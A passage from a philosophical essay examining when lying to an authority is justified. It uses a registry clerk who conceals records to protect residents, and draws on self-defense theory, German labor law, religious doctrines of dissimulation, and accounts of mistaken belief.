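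On this approach, no single percentage counts as a reasonable chance of success. A separate minimum would matter mainly when the stakes are enormous. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 10,000 people is worth ten lives in expectation, so a deceiver could defend a very harmful lie that will almost certainly fail by pointing to a large enough catastrophe. A minimum of, say, 10% would block that argument, but it would also forbid a nearly harmless lie with a 5% chance of saving forty people from prison, which seems a worse mistake. It is better to weigh the chance of success together with the harms and benefits, and to be suspicious of arguments that depend on tiny probabilities.

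None of this helps Wayne, because if his shots avert nothing, any harm they do is excessive. His defenders have therefore looked for something else that futile resistance might achieve.

### Honor and protest

Statman answers that Wayne can still defend his honor. An attacker who treats people as mere objects threatens to degrade them as well as kill them. By resisting, the victims show the attacker, themselves and anyone watching that they are not objects. One leader of the Warsaw uprising described it as a fight for "three lines in history." Statman thinks such resistance always succeeds in defending honor, so it meets the success condition.

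In *Necessity and Liability* (Journal of Practical Ethics, 2016), Bowen asks when the threat to honor arises. In a case borrowed from other philosophers, a woman cannot stop a man who is raping her but could break his wrist. The rapist has already violated her honor, so breaking his wrist would restore it, not defend it. But if restoring honor justifies force, it would also justify breaking his wrist when she sees him in a bar the next day. Frowe tries to rule this out by arguing that the threat to honor lasts only as long as the physical threat. Bowen replies that the woman would then be allowed to do less and less harm as the attack neared its end, which is absurd.

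Bowen also doubts that honor can justify much. Someone who could safely retreat from a would-be killer is not permitted to kill him to defend her honor, though Bowen would perhaps let her break his leg. He asks why she must hurt anyone if her purpose is to express something. People usually condemn wrongs in words, and Gandhi's followers protested peacefully on the Salt March despite British soldiers' brutality.

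Hereth turns this into a dilemma. If victims who do not fight back lose their honor, then rape survivors and people who went quietly to the camps have something to be ashamed of, which is a repugnant conclusion. If they keep their honor, then violence was not necessary to preserve it. Øverland similarly suggests that honor depends on a person's attitude to what he faces, not on whether he puts up futile resistance. Statman published a reply to Hereth in 2023, but the dilemma is serious for anyone who appeals to honor to satisfy the necessity condition.

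*Futile Resistance as Protest* (Flanigan, 2023) gives up the claim that futile resistance is a kind of defense. Its central example is Frederick Douglass, who as an enslaved young man fought a "slave breaker" named Covey after six months of brutal treatment. Douglass resolved to resist whatever happened. He won the fight, and Covey never hurt him again, but Flanigan thinks the resistance would have been justified even if he had lost, because it expressed his rejection of the wrong and was the fitting response to it, as gratitude is to kindness. *Radical Protest and Moral Justification* (Blog of the APA, 2025) likewise argues that the worth of a protest often does not depend on what it will achieve.

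Fitting protest must be proportionate to the wrong and directed at the people responsible. It must also be adequate, which is why, for Flanigan, words are not enough. Just as someone whose life you saved might owe you more than a muttered thank-you, a person facing slavery may need to do more than say no. Flanigan limits the argument to wrongs the victim cannot overcome, because a victim who can stop the attack has less need to express anything.

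In a companion article, *From Self-Defense to Violent Protest*, Flanigan argues that the principles of self-defense permit much less political violence than some of their supporters claim. Someone who resists a state may therefore need the argument from protest more than someone who resists a mugger.

### Can a hidden lie be a protest?

Flanigan does not discuss deception, and Statman's main cases involve people who fight back openly. If we extend their arguments to lies, which neither of them does, those arguments can offer little support for a hidden lie.

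If the superior believes the records are lost, he thinks the clerk has tried to help him and failed. He doesn't know that she has rejected anything. Flanigan says that a protest can be fitting even if the wrongdoer refuses to listen, but perhaps only if he could listen. The superior can't listen to a protest that the clerk has disguised as a routine report.

Flanigan also uses the philosopher P. F. Strawson's distinction between treating someone as a person to argue with and treating him as a problem to manage. Protest belongs to the first kind and self-defense to the second. A lie fits the second much better, because the clerk is trying to control what her superior does and has given up on changing his mind.

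Some lies seem to express defiance. In Sartre's story, Pablo Ibbieta sends the guards to the cemetery to make fools of them, and he expects them to shoot him when they come back with nothing. He doesn't hope to save himself, yet few readers would say that he wrongs the guards. But his joke depends on their finding out, whereas the clerk's lie protects the residents only as long as her superior does not. She cannot justify the lie as a message of defiance, because he will receive that message only if the lie fails.

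Statman's argument gives the clerk slightly more room to justify lying, because he thinks resistance can also communicate something to the resister herself and to a potential audience. She might keep a diary so that people will one day know that someone at the registry refused to cooperate. But she can write down what she thinks of the detentions without lying to anyone. If she wants her superior to know it, she can make it clear by refusing openly. A lie would express her refusal poorly, since people also lie because they are lazy or have taken a bribe.

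The success condition therefore matters more for a secret lie than for Wayne's last shots. If the lie has no realistic chance of protecting anyone, the clerk cannot justify it by what it expresses.

### How long the lie must last

A lie's chance of working depends partly on how long it has to stay hidden. If the risk of exposure is a constant r each month, the chance that the lie is still hidden after t months is (1 − r)^t. With a 5% monthly risk, the lie is more likely than not to have been exposed after 14 months, and the chance that it is still hidden after 24 months is 0.95^24, or about 29%.

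Whether the lie stays hidden is a separate question from whether it averts the harm. The superior may believe for years that the records are lost while the police use their own copy to detain all the residents. Or he may discover the lie after the residents have left the country, when it has already protected them. The clerk therefore needs to estimate how long the lie must stay hidden and how likely it is to protect the residents if it stays hidden that long.

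Suppose that a lie has a 63% chance of preventing the detentions if it stays hidden for as long as necessary, and that the risk of exposure is 5% a month. If the lie has to last only a month, its overall chance is about 60%, the figure used for the clerk's lie so far. Suppose also that exposure would do 10 units of harm to other people, on top of the 6 units that the lie does anyway. The table uses these figures and leaves out any exposure after the lie has served its purpose.

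| Time the lie must last | Chance it stays hidden | Chance it prevents the detentions | Expected harm averted | Expected harm inflicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 95% | 60% | 12.0 | 6.5 |
| 6 months | 74% | 46% | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| 12 months | 54% | 34% | 6.8 | 10.6 |
| 24 months | 29% | 18% | 3.7 | 13.1 |

The one-month lie is easy to defend. The six-month lie is still proportionate, but it is unnecessary if the clerk could refuse at [2, 5], because it inflicts 6.6 more units of harm than refusal and averts only 4.3 more. The one-year lie does more harm than it prevents. A longer lie is harder to defend because it is less likely to succeed and more likely to cause the harm that comes with exposure.

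These costs fall on people who may have had no say in the lie. Besides any loss of trust in the registry, the police may question a colleague who innocently repeated the clerk's story. They may also decide that the residents had an accomplice and treat them more harshly. A failed refusal can do some damage too, but nobody needs to investigate who else was involved. If the lie is exposed after the residents are safe, the colleague still faces questioning, so the clerk should count that risk even when the lie succeeds.

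The calculation is too pessimistic in one way, because it leaves out the value of delay. At a 5% monthly risk, a lie meant to last two years would stay hidden for about thirteen full months on average. If a lawyer needs eight months to get a court to stop the detentions, a lie exposed in the tenth month has succeeded. The monthly risk may also fall once the superior stops looking for the files, or jump whenever an auditor arrives. The clerk can improve her odds by choosing a lie that only has to last until a particular date.

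### Evidence from mass movements

The best-known figures on whether resistance works come from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth's 2020 article *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* extended the record to 2019 and found that both kinds had become less effective. Since 2010, fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and about 8% of violent ones had succeeded.

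These studies compare nonviolence with violence, not openness with secrecy, and a false report about some files is nonviolent, so they don't show that the clerk should resist openly. They also cover campaigns with at least a thousand participants that aimed to bring down a government, end an occupation or win independence. The clerk wants to keep forty people out of detention, and she could do that without weakening the government.

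Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the advantage of nonviolence largely to participation. More people are willing to join a peaceful campaign, and large crowds can persuade soldiers and officials to change sides. A lone deceiver cannot draw a crowd, because people cannot join a resistance they do not know about. The figures may encourage the clerk to refuse publicly if she has reason to think her colleagues or the town would join her. If she would be refusing alone, the figures are almost no help in judging whether her lie would work better.

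## Does it matter whether one protects oneself or others?

The clerk's false report about the records would protect forty residents. Suppose that, before the police ask for any list, her superior uses a form to ask all the clerks whether they belong to the residents' church and whether they object on grounds of conscience to helping the police. Her true answer to both is yes. If she answers no, she will be lying mainly to protect herself.

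### Danger to oneself in criminal law

The Model Penal Code's section on choice of evils treats harm "to himself or to another" alike. German criminal law has two separate rules on necessity, and only one of them applies regardless of who is in danger.

| | Section 34 | Section 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in danger | Anyone | The agent, a relative or someone close |
| What is in danger | Life, limb, liberty, honor, property or another legal interest | Life, limb or liberty |
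| Balance of interests | The interest protected must substantially outweigh the one harmed | No such requirement |
| Effect | The act is lawful | The act is unlawful, but the agent is without guilt |

Suppose the police threaten to lock up the clerk's brother unless she adds an innocent neighbor to their list. The brother's freedom does not substantially outweigh the neighbor's, so section 34 gives her no defense. Section 35 may excuse her, because few people could let a brother go to prison. If the police threatened a stranger instead, she would normally lose that excuse. She can also lose it if the law expects her to accept the danger, for instance because she caused it.

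Article 18 of the *Swiss Criminal Code* reduces the penalty for a person who breaks the law to save "himself or another" from immediate danger, and removes it if nobody could reasonably have expected the person to give up the endangered interest. The article does not require the two people to be close.

In German law, then, closeness affects whether the clerk is to blame, but not whether her act was permissible. That seems right, because her love for her brother explains why she gave in but gives the neighbor no reason to accept going to prison in his place. Section 34 is therefore the better guide to what she may do, and it treats a danger to her like a danger to anyone else.

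### The right to lie to an employer

German labor law has a more specific rule for questions like those on the form. An employer can normally rescind a contract that an applicant obtained by fraudulent deception, but if the employer had no right to ask the question, the applicant may lie. Orrick's *Job Interviews in Germany* (2013) stresses that this is more than a right to remain silent, and lists religion, party membership and pregnancy among the subjects that courts have barred employers from asking about.

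Bodenbach (2005), in *Right to lie in the context of recruitment*, discusses a pregnant woman who is asked in a job interview whether she is pregnant. If she says yes, she will probably not get the job. If she declines to answer, most employers will assume she is pregnant, because a woman who was not would say so. The ban on the question would then not protect her. According to Bodenbach, the courts do not consider her lie fraudulent, especially because she has no other effective defense.

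Silence, like an open refusal at the registry, reveals less when it is common. Suppose 10 applicants out of 100 are pregnant and the other 90 all answer no. Anyone who declines to answer must then be pregnant. If the 10 declined along with 40 of the others on principle, only 10 of the 50 who declined would be pregnant, and silence would hide them fairly well. But one applicant cannot make the others decline. Universität Marburg's *Merkblatt Fragerecht der Arbeitgeberin/des Arbeitgebers* (2026), a personnel leaflet, confirms that applicants may answer falsely but recommends politely pointing out that the question is impermissible. For a pregnant applicant, pointing this out is no safer than silence unless many others do it too.

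Teaching notes from Universität Trier describe the rule as a right to lie that resembles self-defense. The two are alike in that the employer starts the conflict by asking. But the right depends on what the employer is entitled to know, which courts decide by weighing interests.

In *6 AZR 339/11* (2012), a case before Germany's Federal Labor Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht), an engineer applying to teach at a state school signed a form declaring that prosecutors had not investigated him in the past three years, although he knew of investigations they had since closed. The state learned of them after receiving an anonymous letter and dismissed him. The court held that an employer needs a legitimate interest in the answer, and that the applicant's interest in secrecy must not outweigh it. A blanket question about closed investigations failed this test, so the state could not dismiss him merely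 for answering it falsely. It could, however, have looked into the incidents and perhaps found him unfit to teach.

The Bundesarbeitsgericht's *2 AZR 479/09* (2011) is closer to the clerk's case because it concerned political convictions. A man who had been active in the NPD, a legal far-right party, signed a declaration that he belonged to no organization opposed to the democratic constitutional order. A regional tax office hired him, and he went on to work in its printing and mailing center. When the state learned of his politics, it tried to dismiss him and later to rescind the contract for deception, but failed at both. The court held that a public employer may not ask in general terms whether an applicant belongs to an anti-constitutional organization, because it is the employer's job to judge which organizations those are. The employer must ask about specific facts that matter for the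 post. The loyalty owed also depends on the post, and in some jobs employees need only refrain from actively fighting the constitution.

These rulings concern job applicants, so they apply to a clerk already in her post only by analogy. On the same approach, her superior is not entitled to ask about her church, and she may falsely deny belonging to it. He has a legitimate interest in knowing whether she will release records when the law requires it, so the right would not cover a lie about that. But he has no legitimate interest in learning which clerks would obey an unlawful order.

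The right to lie does little damage to trust, because employers can still rely on the answers to questions they are entitled to ask. It also covers only what people say about themselves, so the clerk could not use it to defend a false report that the records are lost.

### Mental reservation and taqiyya

Religious minorities worked out conditions for lying about their convictions long before labor courts did. Perez Zagorin's *Ways of Lying* (1990), a history of dissimulation in early modern Europe, discusses the Catholic doctrine of mental reservation, which the sixteenth-century Spanish canonist Martín de Azpilcueta did much to develop. He held that a statement can be partly spoken and partly thought, and is true if the whole is true. A householder hiding a priest could tell the authorities "I have not seen him" and silently add "so as to tell you," though by the definition used here he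 is still lying.

Defenders of equivocation required a just cause. The English Jesuit Henry Garnet, who wrote when officials were hunting priests, thought people could equivocate if the questioner had no authority to ask or was abusing that authority. This is close to the German idea of an impermissible question. But Catholic moralists did not let believers deny the faith, even to save their lives.

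The condition of a just cause was easy to interpret too broadly. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the claim that such a cause exists whenever a mental reservation is "necessary or useful" for protecting one's body, honor or property. He had good reason to object to "useful," since almost every lie is useful to the person telling it. Later moralists generally allowed only reservations that a listener could detect from the circumstances, such as a servant's conventional "He is not at home."

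Taqiyya, the concealment of one's beliefs under threat, is best known from Shia Islam, whose followers often lived under hostile rulers. Sunni scholars also accept that people may hide their faith under duress. The Qur'an exempts from blame a believer who is forced to deny the faith but remains faithful at heart. Etan Kohlberg's *Some Imāmī-Shīʿī Views on Taqiyya* (1975) describes how Shia scholars limited the practice. The theologian al-Mufid (d. 1022) thought taqiyya was sometimes a duty, sometimes merely allowed and sometimes better avoided. The danger could be to the believer or to fellow believers. According to a saying attributed to the imam Muhammad al-Baqir, taqiyya exists to prevent bloodshed and so does not apply where it would cause bloodshed.

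Under these rules the clerk could deny her church to stay out of prison, but she could not prove her loyalty by helping to kill a resident. Both traditions require more than a wish to keep one's beliefs private, and both limit the weight given to the believer's own safety. They also assume that her faith will survive the lie, and they offer much less guidance on threats to the conviction itself.

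### Giving extra weight to oneself

Some philosophers think people may favor themselves even when doing so harms someone who is not liable to harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a man trapped at the bottom of a well while the wind blows an innocent person down on top of him. He can survive only by vaporizing her with a ray gun. Killing one person to save another is not a lesser evil, but Nancy Davis and Jonathan Quong defend a prerogative to give one's own interests extra weight. Quong treats this prerogative as a separate justification for harming.

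Suppose a clerk would suffer 4 units of harm if she answered a form honestly, and an innocent superior would suffer 6 if the clerk lied. The lie is disproportionate if both people's interests count equally. But if the clerk may count her own interests double, her harm counts as 8 and the lie is proportionate.

But her superior has the same prerogative. If he would lose his job for failing to identify her, that prerogative could justify his tricking her into revealing her beliefs. Critics also ask why a starving person may not eat a baby if self-preference can justify harming the innocent. Quong and others answer with further principles that limit whom one may harm. At the least, the clerk should not be allowed to divert suspicion from herself by reporting the archivist as a church member.

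Seth Lazar instead gives extra weight to people to whom the agent owes special duties, and lets that weight affect what counts as the lesser evil. On his view, it could matter that one of the forty residents is the clerk's brother.

These arguments conflict with an old suspicion of people who judge their own case. John Locke thought that self-love makes people partial to themselves and their friends. If the clerk already overestimates her own loss by half and then counts it double, she gives it three times its proper weight. So even if she has a prerogative, she should hesitate to rely on it in a close case. She should be equally cautious about lying for her brother.

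Lying for strangers removes some of this partiality, but it doesn't guarantee good judgment. In *Paternalistic Lying and Deception*, Stokke distinguishes selfish lies, meant to benefit the liar, from altruistic lies, meant to benefit others. Selfish lies may be easier to accept when people tell them in self-defense. Altruistic lies can harm people, including third parties, and Stokke calls an altruistic lie "balanced" when the liar expects it to do some harm. The clerk's false report about the records is a balanced lie. She can accept a risk to herself, but she can't accept one on the residents' behalf.

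Bernard Williams gives a different reason for caring about one's own part in events. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), he imagines George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. George could take a job in a weapons laboratory, where he would do less damage than the zealous rival who will otherwise get it. Williams thinks a theory requiring George to take the job attacks his integrity, because it treats his deepest commitments as one more item in a calculation.

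This is a good argument for letting the clerk refuse to compile the list, even if someone else will do it, but it gives less support to lying on the form. George protects his integrity by openly turning the job down. If the clerk declares that she has no objection to helping the police, she disowns the commitment she wants to protect. She may still have good reason to lie, but integrity gives her reasons both for and against it.

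### Life, freedom to act and conviction

Whether the clerk's false answer is justified depends on what will happen to clerks who answer honestly. If the police will arrest them, anyone can recognize that prison is a harm, even a superior who thinks the clerk's beliefs are foolish. This danger can count toward necessity whether it threatens the clerk or a stranger.

Suppose instead that the superior will move objectors to the mail room. The clerk then can't shield the residents, but nobody will order her to compile the list, so her integrity is fairly safe. Being forced to act against her conscience would burden her, but losing the chance to block other people's actions is mainly a loss to those she could have helped, and she should count it as theirs.

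If she stays in her post, she can lie about the records when the order comes, which on the earlier numbers inflicts 6 units of harm and averts 12. If there is a 30% chance that the order will come, staying is worth 30% of the difference, or 1.8 units. The false answer is therefore proportionate only if it does no more than 1.8 units of harm, unless it also spares her some other loss. She cannot add another 20 units on the grounds that her values matter deeply to her, because the residents' safety is already in the calculation.

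In a third version, objectors must attend a six-week course, after which most of them support the detentions. The clerk fears that she will change her mind too. Whether this would harm her depends partly on how the course works. If the lecturers show her a genuine evacuation plan, she will lose a false belief and be better off. If they keep her awake for days and threaten her family until she agrees with them, they will injure her whatever she ends up believing. We can count that injury, as we can count a beating, when judging whether deception is necessary.

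The hard case is a course that uses ordinary persuasion. Nobody hurts or threatens the clerk, but she expects the course to make her values worse.

### When values set their own scales

To show that the lie is proportionate, the clerk has to say how bad it would be to lose her conviction that the detentions are wrong. She thinks losing it would be terrible because she thinks detaining the residents is terrible, so she is using the conviction itself to judge how much it matters to protect it.

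Suppose she puts the loss at 20 units and the harm of the lie at 6. The lie is easily proportionate by her present values, but by the values she would hold after the course, it averts no harm and keeps her in error. A broken arm is different because she would regard it as a harm both before and after the course.

A colleague with opposite values could reason the same way. He thinks the residents are dangerous, and a new superior wants to send him to a course on their rights. He expects the course to make him weak and gullible, puts that loss at 20 units, and lies about his opinions to avoid going. If the strength of a conviction were enough to justify protecting it by deception, both clerks would be justified, and a fanatic would have a better case than either.

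The clerk might reply that everyone has to judge from the values they hold. This is true, and the circularity does not show that her values are mistaken. If the detentions are wrong, it would be bad for her to start supporting them. But her judgment that this change would be bad only repeats her judgment that the detentions are wrong, so she should not treat it as new evidence that she is right or as a separate reason for lying.

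She can avoid much of the problem by asking whether her argument would still work if she held the opposite values. A claim not to be imprisoned, not to be broken down by threats, or to keep some beliefs private from an employer passes this test. The Federal Labor Court's ruling about the tax office protected a far-right activist, and it would protect his opponents on the same terms. A claim to keep particular values because they are right does not pass.

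The harm to the residents can still count, because other people can assess it without sharing all the clerk's values. A judge, for example, can examine whether the detentions are lawful. If losing her conviction would make the clerk help detain innocent people, she has the same kind of reason to prevent that as to prevent anyone else from helping. She must estimate how likely she is to change her mind and how much difference her help would make.

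She also has a milder option than lying. If the course consists only of lectures, she can attend, argue with the lecturers, and leave a written account of her present reasons with a friend who disagrees with the course. Afterwards the friend can ask which of those reasons she now rejects, and why. This partly protects her from gradual pressure while leaving her open to correction. If she lied on the form, she would avoid the pressure but also miss anything the lecturers knew that she did not.

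## What if the deceiver is mistaken about the facts?

A clerk can weigh every harm carefully and still be wrong about the facts. Suppose Vera, a clerk in a town registry, receives an order to list forty residents. She asks her superior why, and he says he doesn't know. In the file she finds a police memo about detaining those residents without a judge's approval. The signature is genuine, and when she phones the court, nobody there has heard of any warrants. She falsely reports that the records are lost. In fact, the police wrote the memo for a training exercise, and the town needs the list because the river is rising.

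Otto works in another town and receives a similar order. A neighbor who lies about almost everything tells him that the police plan to detain the residents unlawfully, and Otto believes it without checking. He too reports that the records are lost. This time the neighbor is right. Otto's lie keeps forty people out of detention, and nothing milder would have worked.

### Facts, evidence and beliefs

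Philosophers often use three standards, which Derek Parfit named, to judge someone who is mistaken about the facts. An act is right in the fact-relative sense if all the relevant facts support it, including facts that nobody knows. It is right in the evidence-relative sense if the agent's evidence gives her good reason to believe in facts that would support it. It is right in the belief-relative sense if it would be right supposing her beliefs about the facts were true.

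| Standard | Vera's lie | Otto's lie |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-relative | Wrong | Right |
| Evidence-relative | Right | Wrong |
| Belief-relative | Right | Right |

Both clerks meet the belief-relative standard, and so would a clerk who hid the records because of a dream. That standard may help us judge people's motives, but it can't be the test of whether a lie was justified, because anyone with a firm enough conviction would pass.

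Choosing between the other two is harder. Vera checked what she could but left forty people in the path of a flood. Otto protected forty people, but nobody would want him to make his next decision the same way.

### Lazar's hidden button

Lazar judges necessity by the defender's evidence, so a man may shoot his attacker if he cannot know that a hidden button beneath his desk would raise a barrier between them. *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* adds two cases. In one, the defender aims at his attacker's leg and severs an artery, killing her, although a bullet to the head would have lodged harmlessly in her skull. In the other, he throws a grenade at an attacker standing next to a bystander, when he could have used a gun, and by luck both of them survive.

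If necessity depends on all the facts, the two killings were unnecessary and the grenade was necessary, but most people would judge the cases the other way round. Lazar calls the fact-relative reading "a very short route to pacifism" because some perfectly placed shot would nearly always have spared the attacker.

A critic could object that defenders know about such shots too, so their killings also fail the evidence-relative test. Lazar answers that a defender may know a harmless shot exists without knowing which one it is. Lazar also considers keeping the fact-relative standard and applying it to risks, so that the defender must choose the less risky option. This gives the right result for the grenade but not for the button, since pressing it really would have risked less harm.

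His argument carries over to lies. Some honest sentence would probably persuade almost any superior to drop an order, even if the clerk can't think of it. On a fact-relative reading, then, hardly any lie would be necessary. Mahon, who thinks that deception is always wrong, might welcome that result but not the argument for it, since he objects to how lies treat people, whether or not honest words would have worked.

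But the hidden button example doesn't help Vera's case much, because the man at the desk is mistaken about his options, while she is mistaken about the threat. Someone can agree that unknown options don't count and still insist that there must be a real threat to defend against.

### Thomson's case for the facts

In *Self-Defense*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1991) describes a man who hates you and chases you across a meadow in a truck. She thinks you may blow up the truck with your antitank gun, but only if you actually need to, so if shouting a threat would stop him, you ought to shout. In her second case, the driver is blameless because a villain has injected him with a drug that made him temporarily insane. In her third, a villain pushes a fat man off a cliff toward the deck where you are lying, and you can save yourself only by moving an awning so that he falls to his death on the road.

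Thomson thinks you are permitted, not merely excused, to defend yourself in all three cases. Since the fat man isn't to blame and isn't even doing anything, she concludes that an attacker's fault doesn't matter when it is his life or yours. The permission depends on whether he will in fact kill you otherwise, in violation of your right.

In an earlier essay, *Imposing Risks*, Thomson gives a simple reason for caring about the facts, which is that when people ask her for moral advice, she tries to find out what is the case and not only what they believe. A colleague who knew about the training exercise would tell Vera about the river rather than tell her to go ahead because her evidence was good. Defenders of the evidence-relative standard can reply that his advice would change her evidence and therefore what she ought to do. That seems right, but Vera cares about her evidence only because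 she cares about the residents and has no better way to find out what will happen to them.

Thomson's critics point to cases of uncertainty. *Self-Defense and Culpability* (McMahan 2005) discusses Ferzan's example of a man who loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the chambers, points the gun at someone's head and starts to squeeze the trigger. People tend to think that the victim may kill him, even if the gun would not have fired. On a strictly fact-relative view, the victim would then have only an excuse for killing him. Thomson's article leaves open what to say when a harm is merely probable, but the harms that people consider deceiving an authority to prevent are almost always of this kind.

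McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, finds such examples less persuasive. He imagines a villain who aims a gun at his victim, when neither of them knows it is empty. If the victim knew, she would clearly not be justified in killing him. McMahan finds it odd that her ignorance could justify the killing, and suggests that she is fully excused instead.

### Jackson's three drugs

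An example in Jackson (1991), *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, gives a stronger reason not to rely on the facts alone. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor but unpleasant skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure him and the other will kill him, but she cannot tell which.

Suppose that relief is worth 8 units, a cure is worth 10 and death is worth −1,000. Drugs B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1,000, or −495, so Jill should obviously prescribe drug A. Yet she knows that drug A is not the best choice in the fact-relative sense, because one of the others would cure him. If she aimed only at what is best given all the facts, she would have to prescribe B or C and take a 50% risk of killing him.

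She would do no better by acting on her best guess. If a test showed that B was 90% likely to be the cure, her guess that B was the best drug would probably be right, but B's expected value would still be 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000, or −91. Heydari Fard (2018), in *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem*, quotes Jackson's conclusion that a guide to action must somehow "be present to the agent's mind."

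Vera faces the same kind of choice before she phones the court. Suppose she thinks detention is 60% likely and an innocent purpose, such as an evacuation, is 40% likely. She can hand over the list, lie, or openly offer to phone the residents herself. The table gives invented figures for the harm that would follow from each option.

| Option | If the police plan detentions | If the town plans an evacuation | Expected harm |
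|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over the list | 20 | 0 | 12 |
| Report that the records are lost | 2 | 30 | 13.2 |
| Offer to phone the residents | 5 | 3 | 4.2 |

Her best guess is that the police plan detentions, and if they do, lying is the best option. But lying has the worst expected result of the three options. She should phone the residents, even though phoning would never be the best option if she knew all the facts. On these figures, she should lie only if she is more than 90% sure that the police plan detentions. She might reach 95% after checking the signature and speaking to the court, and lying would then have an expected harm of 3.4, against 4.9 for phoning.

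Helen Frowe combines the two approaches. She thinks that what a defender may do depends on how things look to the defender, but whether the other person is liable depends on the facts. Steinhoff, in *Helen Frowe's "Practical Account of Self-Defence"*, objects that she is solving a problem that does not exist, because a fact-based account of permissibility can guide action well. Such an account does give Vera a reason to find out what the list is for, but it is much less help once she has run out of ways to find out, as Jill has. Frowe's division is better for a deceiver, because Vera has to decide using her evidence, and a misleading memo doesn't take away her superior's rights.

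### The innocent twin

McMahan's best-known example concerns a man whose car breaks down on a stormy night. The man doesn't know that his identical twin, a notorious murderer, has just escaped from prison. He knocks at the nearest house to ask for help. The frightened resident takes him for the murderer and lunges at him with a knife.

Most people believe that the innocent twin may kill the resident if he has no other way to survive, but they disagree about why. On Thomson's account, the resident is liable because he will otherwise violate the twin's right not to be killed. McMahan thinks the resident is liable because he is morally responsible for the threat. He chose to use deadly force knowing that he might be wrong, so it is fairer for him than for the twin to bear the harm from his mistake. Those who think that only blameworthy people are liable must say that the resident isn't liable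 and justify the killing in some other way, such as by the twin's prerogative to favor his own life.

As with an official under orders, the idea that the resident took a gamble is less convincing if he had no acceptable alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which the escaped twin is a notorious child-killer and the resident has a child in the house. A parent with that evidence seems to have a duty to fight.

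Quong avoids this problem by basing the resident's liability on his treating the twin as someone with no right against attack. But his account has an awkward result for liars. Suppose Vera and another clerk both deceive their superior. The other clerk believes that he is part of the plot and has lost his right to the truth, while Vera thinks that he is innocent and that she is infringing his right as the lesser evil. Both are mistaken, and both leave the residents in danger. On Quong's account, the other clerk is liable because she treats her superior as lacking a right that he has, but Vera is not. David Clark objects to this feature, and it does seem strange that Vera should be safe from countermeasures because she thought better of the man she deceived.

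The responsibility account is more plausible for deception than for killing. If Vera is liable, her superior may search her desk, lock her out of the archive or trick her into revealing where the files are. She could lose her right not to be treated in these ways without losing her right to life, just as an official can lose his right to an honest answer.

### Resistance, help and compensation

Suppose, contrary to Frowe's view, that Vera's evidence did determine her superior's rights. The consequences would be hard to accept.

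| Question | If Vera's evidence determines his rights | If the facts determine them |
|---|---|---|
| May he resist the deception? | No | Yes |
| May an archivist who knows about the flood help him? | No | Yes |
| Does he have a claim to compensation? | No | Yes |

It would be absurd to require the archivist to keep quiet while the water rose just because Vera had good grounds for her mistake. The facts matter in Otto's case too. If Otto's superior knows that the detentions are unlawful, the superior has no right to force the files out of him, and the archivist should not help the superior do so, even though Otto was careless. Someone who discovers how little evidence Otto had may criticize him, but shouldn't expose the lie while the residents still depend on it.

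There are limits to what an innocent superior may do to Vera. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if the twin could save himself by stepping aside, he would seem to wrong the resident by killing him. Similarly, if Vera's superior can get the addresses from the post office in ten minutes, he should not have her arrested to make her talk.

The right to resist is nearly useless to Vera's superior, though, because unlike the twin, who can see the knife, he doesn't know that there is anything to resist. The archivist can help him only if she happens to hear what Vera told him. A mistaken deceiver therefore leaves her victim less able to protect himself than many mistaken attackers do. This gives her a reason to demand better evidence than the size of the harm alone would warrant.

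Whether a mistaken deceiver owes compensation to the person she deceived may also depend on how he contributed to her mistake. Bolinger (2020), in *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense*, compares two women who each use a stun gun on someone harmless. An extremely reliable source tells one of them, a dignitary, that a man is an assassin, and she stuns him when he comes to shake her hand. The other, Dahlia, is walking home at night when a man follows her, stops whenever she stops, and then rushes at her in an alley. She stuns him, but he only wanted to scare her. Most people think the dignitary, though blameless, wrongs the man and owes him an apology and compensation, but they don't think Dahlia owes anything.

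The dignitary may have had the better evidence, so strength of evidence can't explain the difference. Bolinger appeals instead to a fair distribution of risk. People risk being harmed both by attackers and by defenders who are mistaken. If everyone judged for themselves, the people quickest to use force would be safest, and groups that others distrust would suffer most of the mistakes. A shared understanding of which actions signal aggression can spread the risk more fairly, because people can avoid those actions. Dahlia's pursuer could easily have done so, but the dignitary's victim had no way of knowing what the source had said about him.

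Vera's case resembles the dignitary's, since her superior had no part in the memo. The result would change if he had thought the usual form was a nuisance and so told her to hide the order from the inspector and enter a false purpose in the log. An office can make such signals clearer by requiring every request for a list to state its legal basis. A superior who ignores that rule has less reason to complain when a clerk misreads his intentions.

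Clark (2025) suggests in *Mistaken Defense and the Unbundling of Rights* that a person can keep a right but lose the benefits that usually come with it. A man who threatens someone with an unloaded gun may keep his right not to be harmed, but lose his standing to complain and his claim to compensation. If Vera's superior had forged the memo as a practical joke, he could hardly claim compensation from her for the afternoon he spent searching. The residents would keep all their claims, since they had no part in the joke.

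### The law of mistaken necessity

English criminal courts give two answers to how good a mistaken defendant's reasons must be. In *R v Gladstone Williams* (1983), a man named Mason had seen a youth rob a woman and was struggling to hold him. Williams saw only the struggle, thought Mason was attacking the youth, and punched him. Mason falsely claimed to be a police officer and could not prove it. The trial judge told the jury that Williams's mistake had to be reasonable. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, holding that an honest belief is enough for self-defense or the defense of others. Whether the belief was reasonable matters only in helping the jury decide whether the defendant really held it.

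The House of Lords took a stricter view of duress in *R v Hasan* (2005). Hasan said that he had committed a burglary because a violent drug dealer had threatened him and his family. Lord Bingham held that a defendant's belief in such a threat must be reasonable as well as genuine. The difference makes some sense, because a person who thinks she is stopping an attacker doesn't mean to use force unlawfully, while a person under duress usually knows that she is committing a crime against someone who has done nothing to her.

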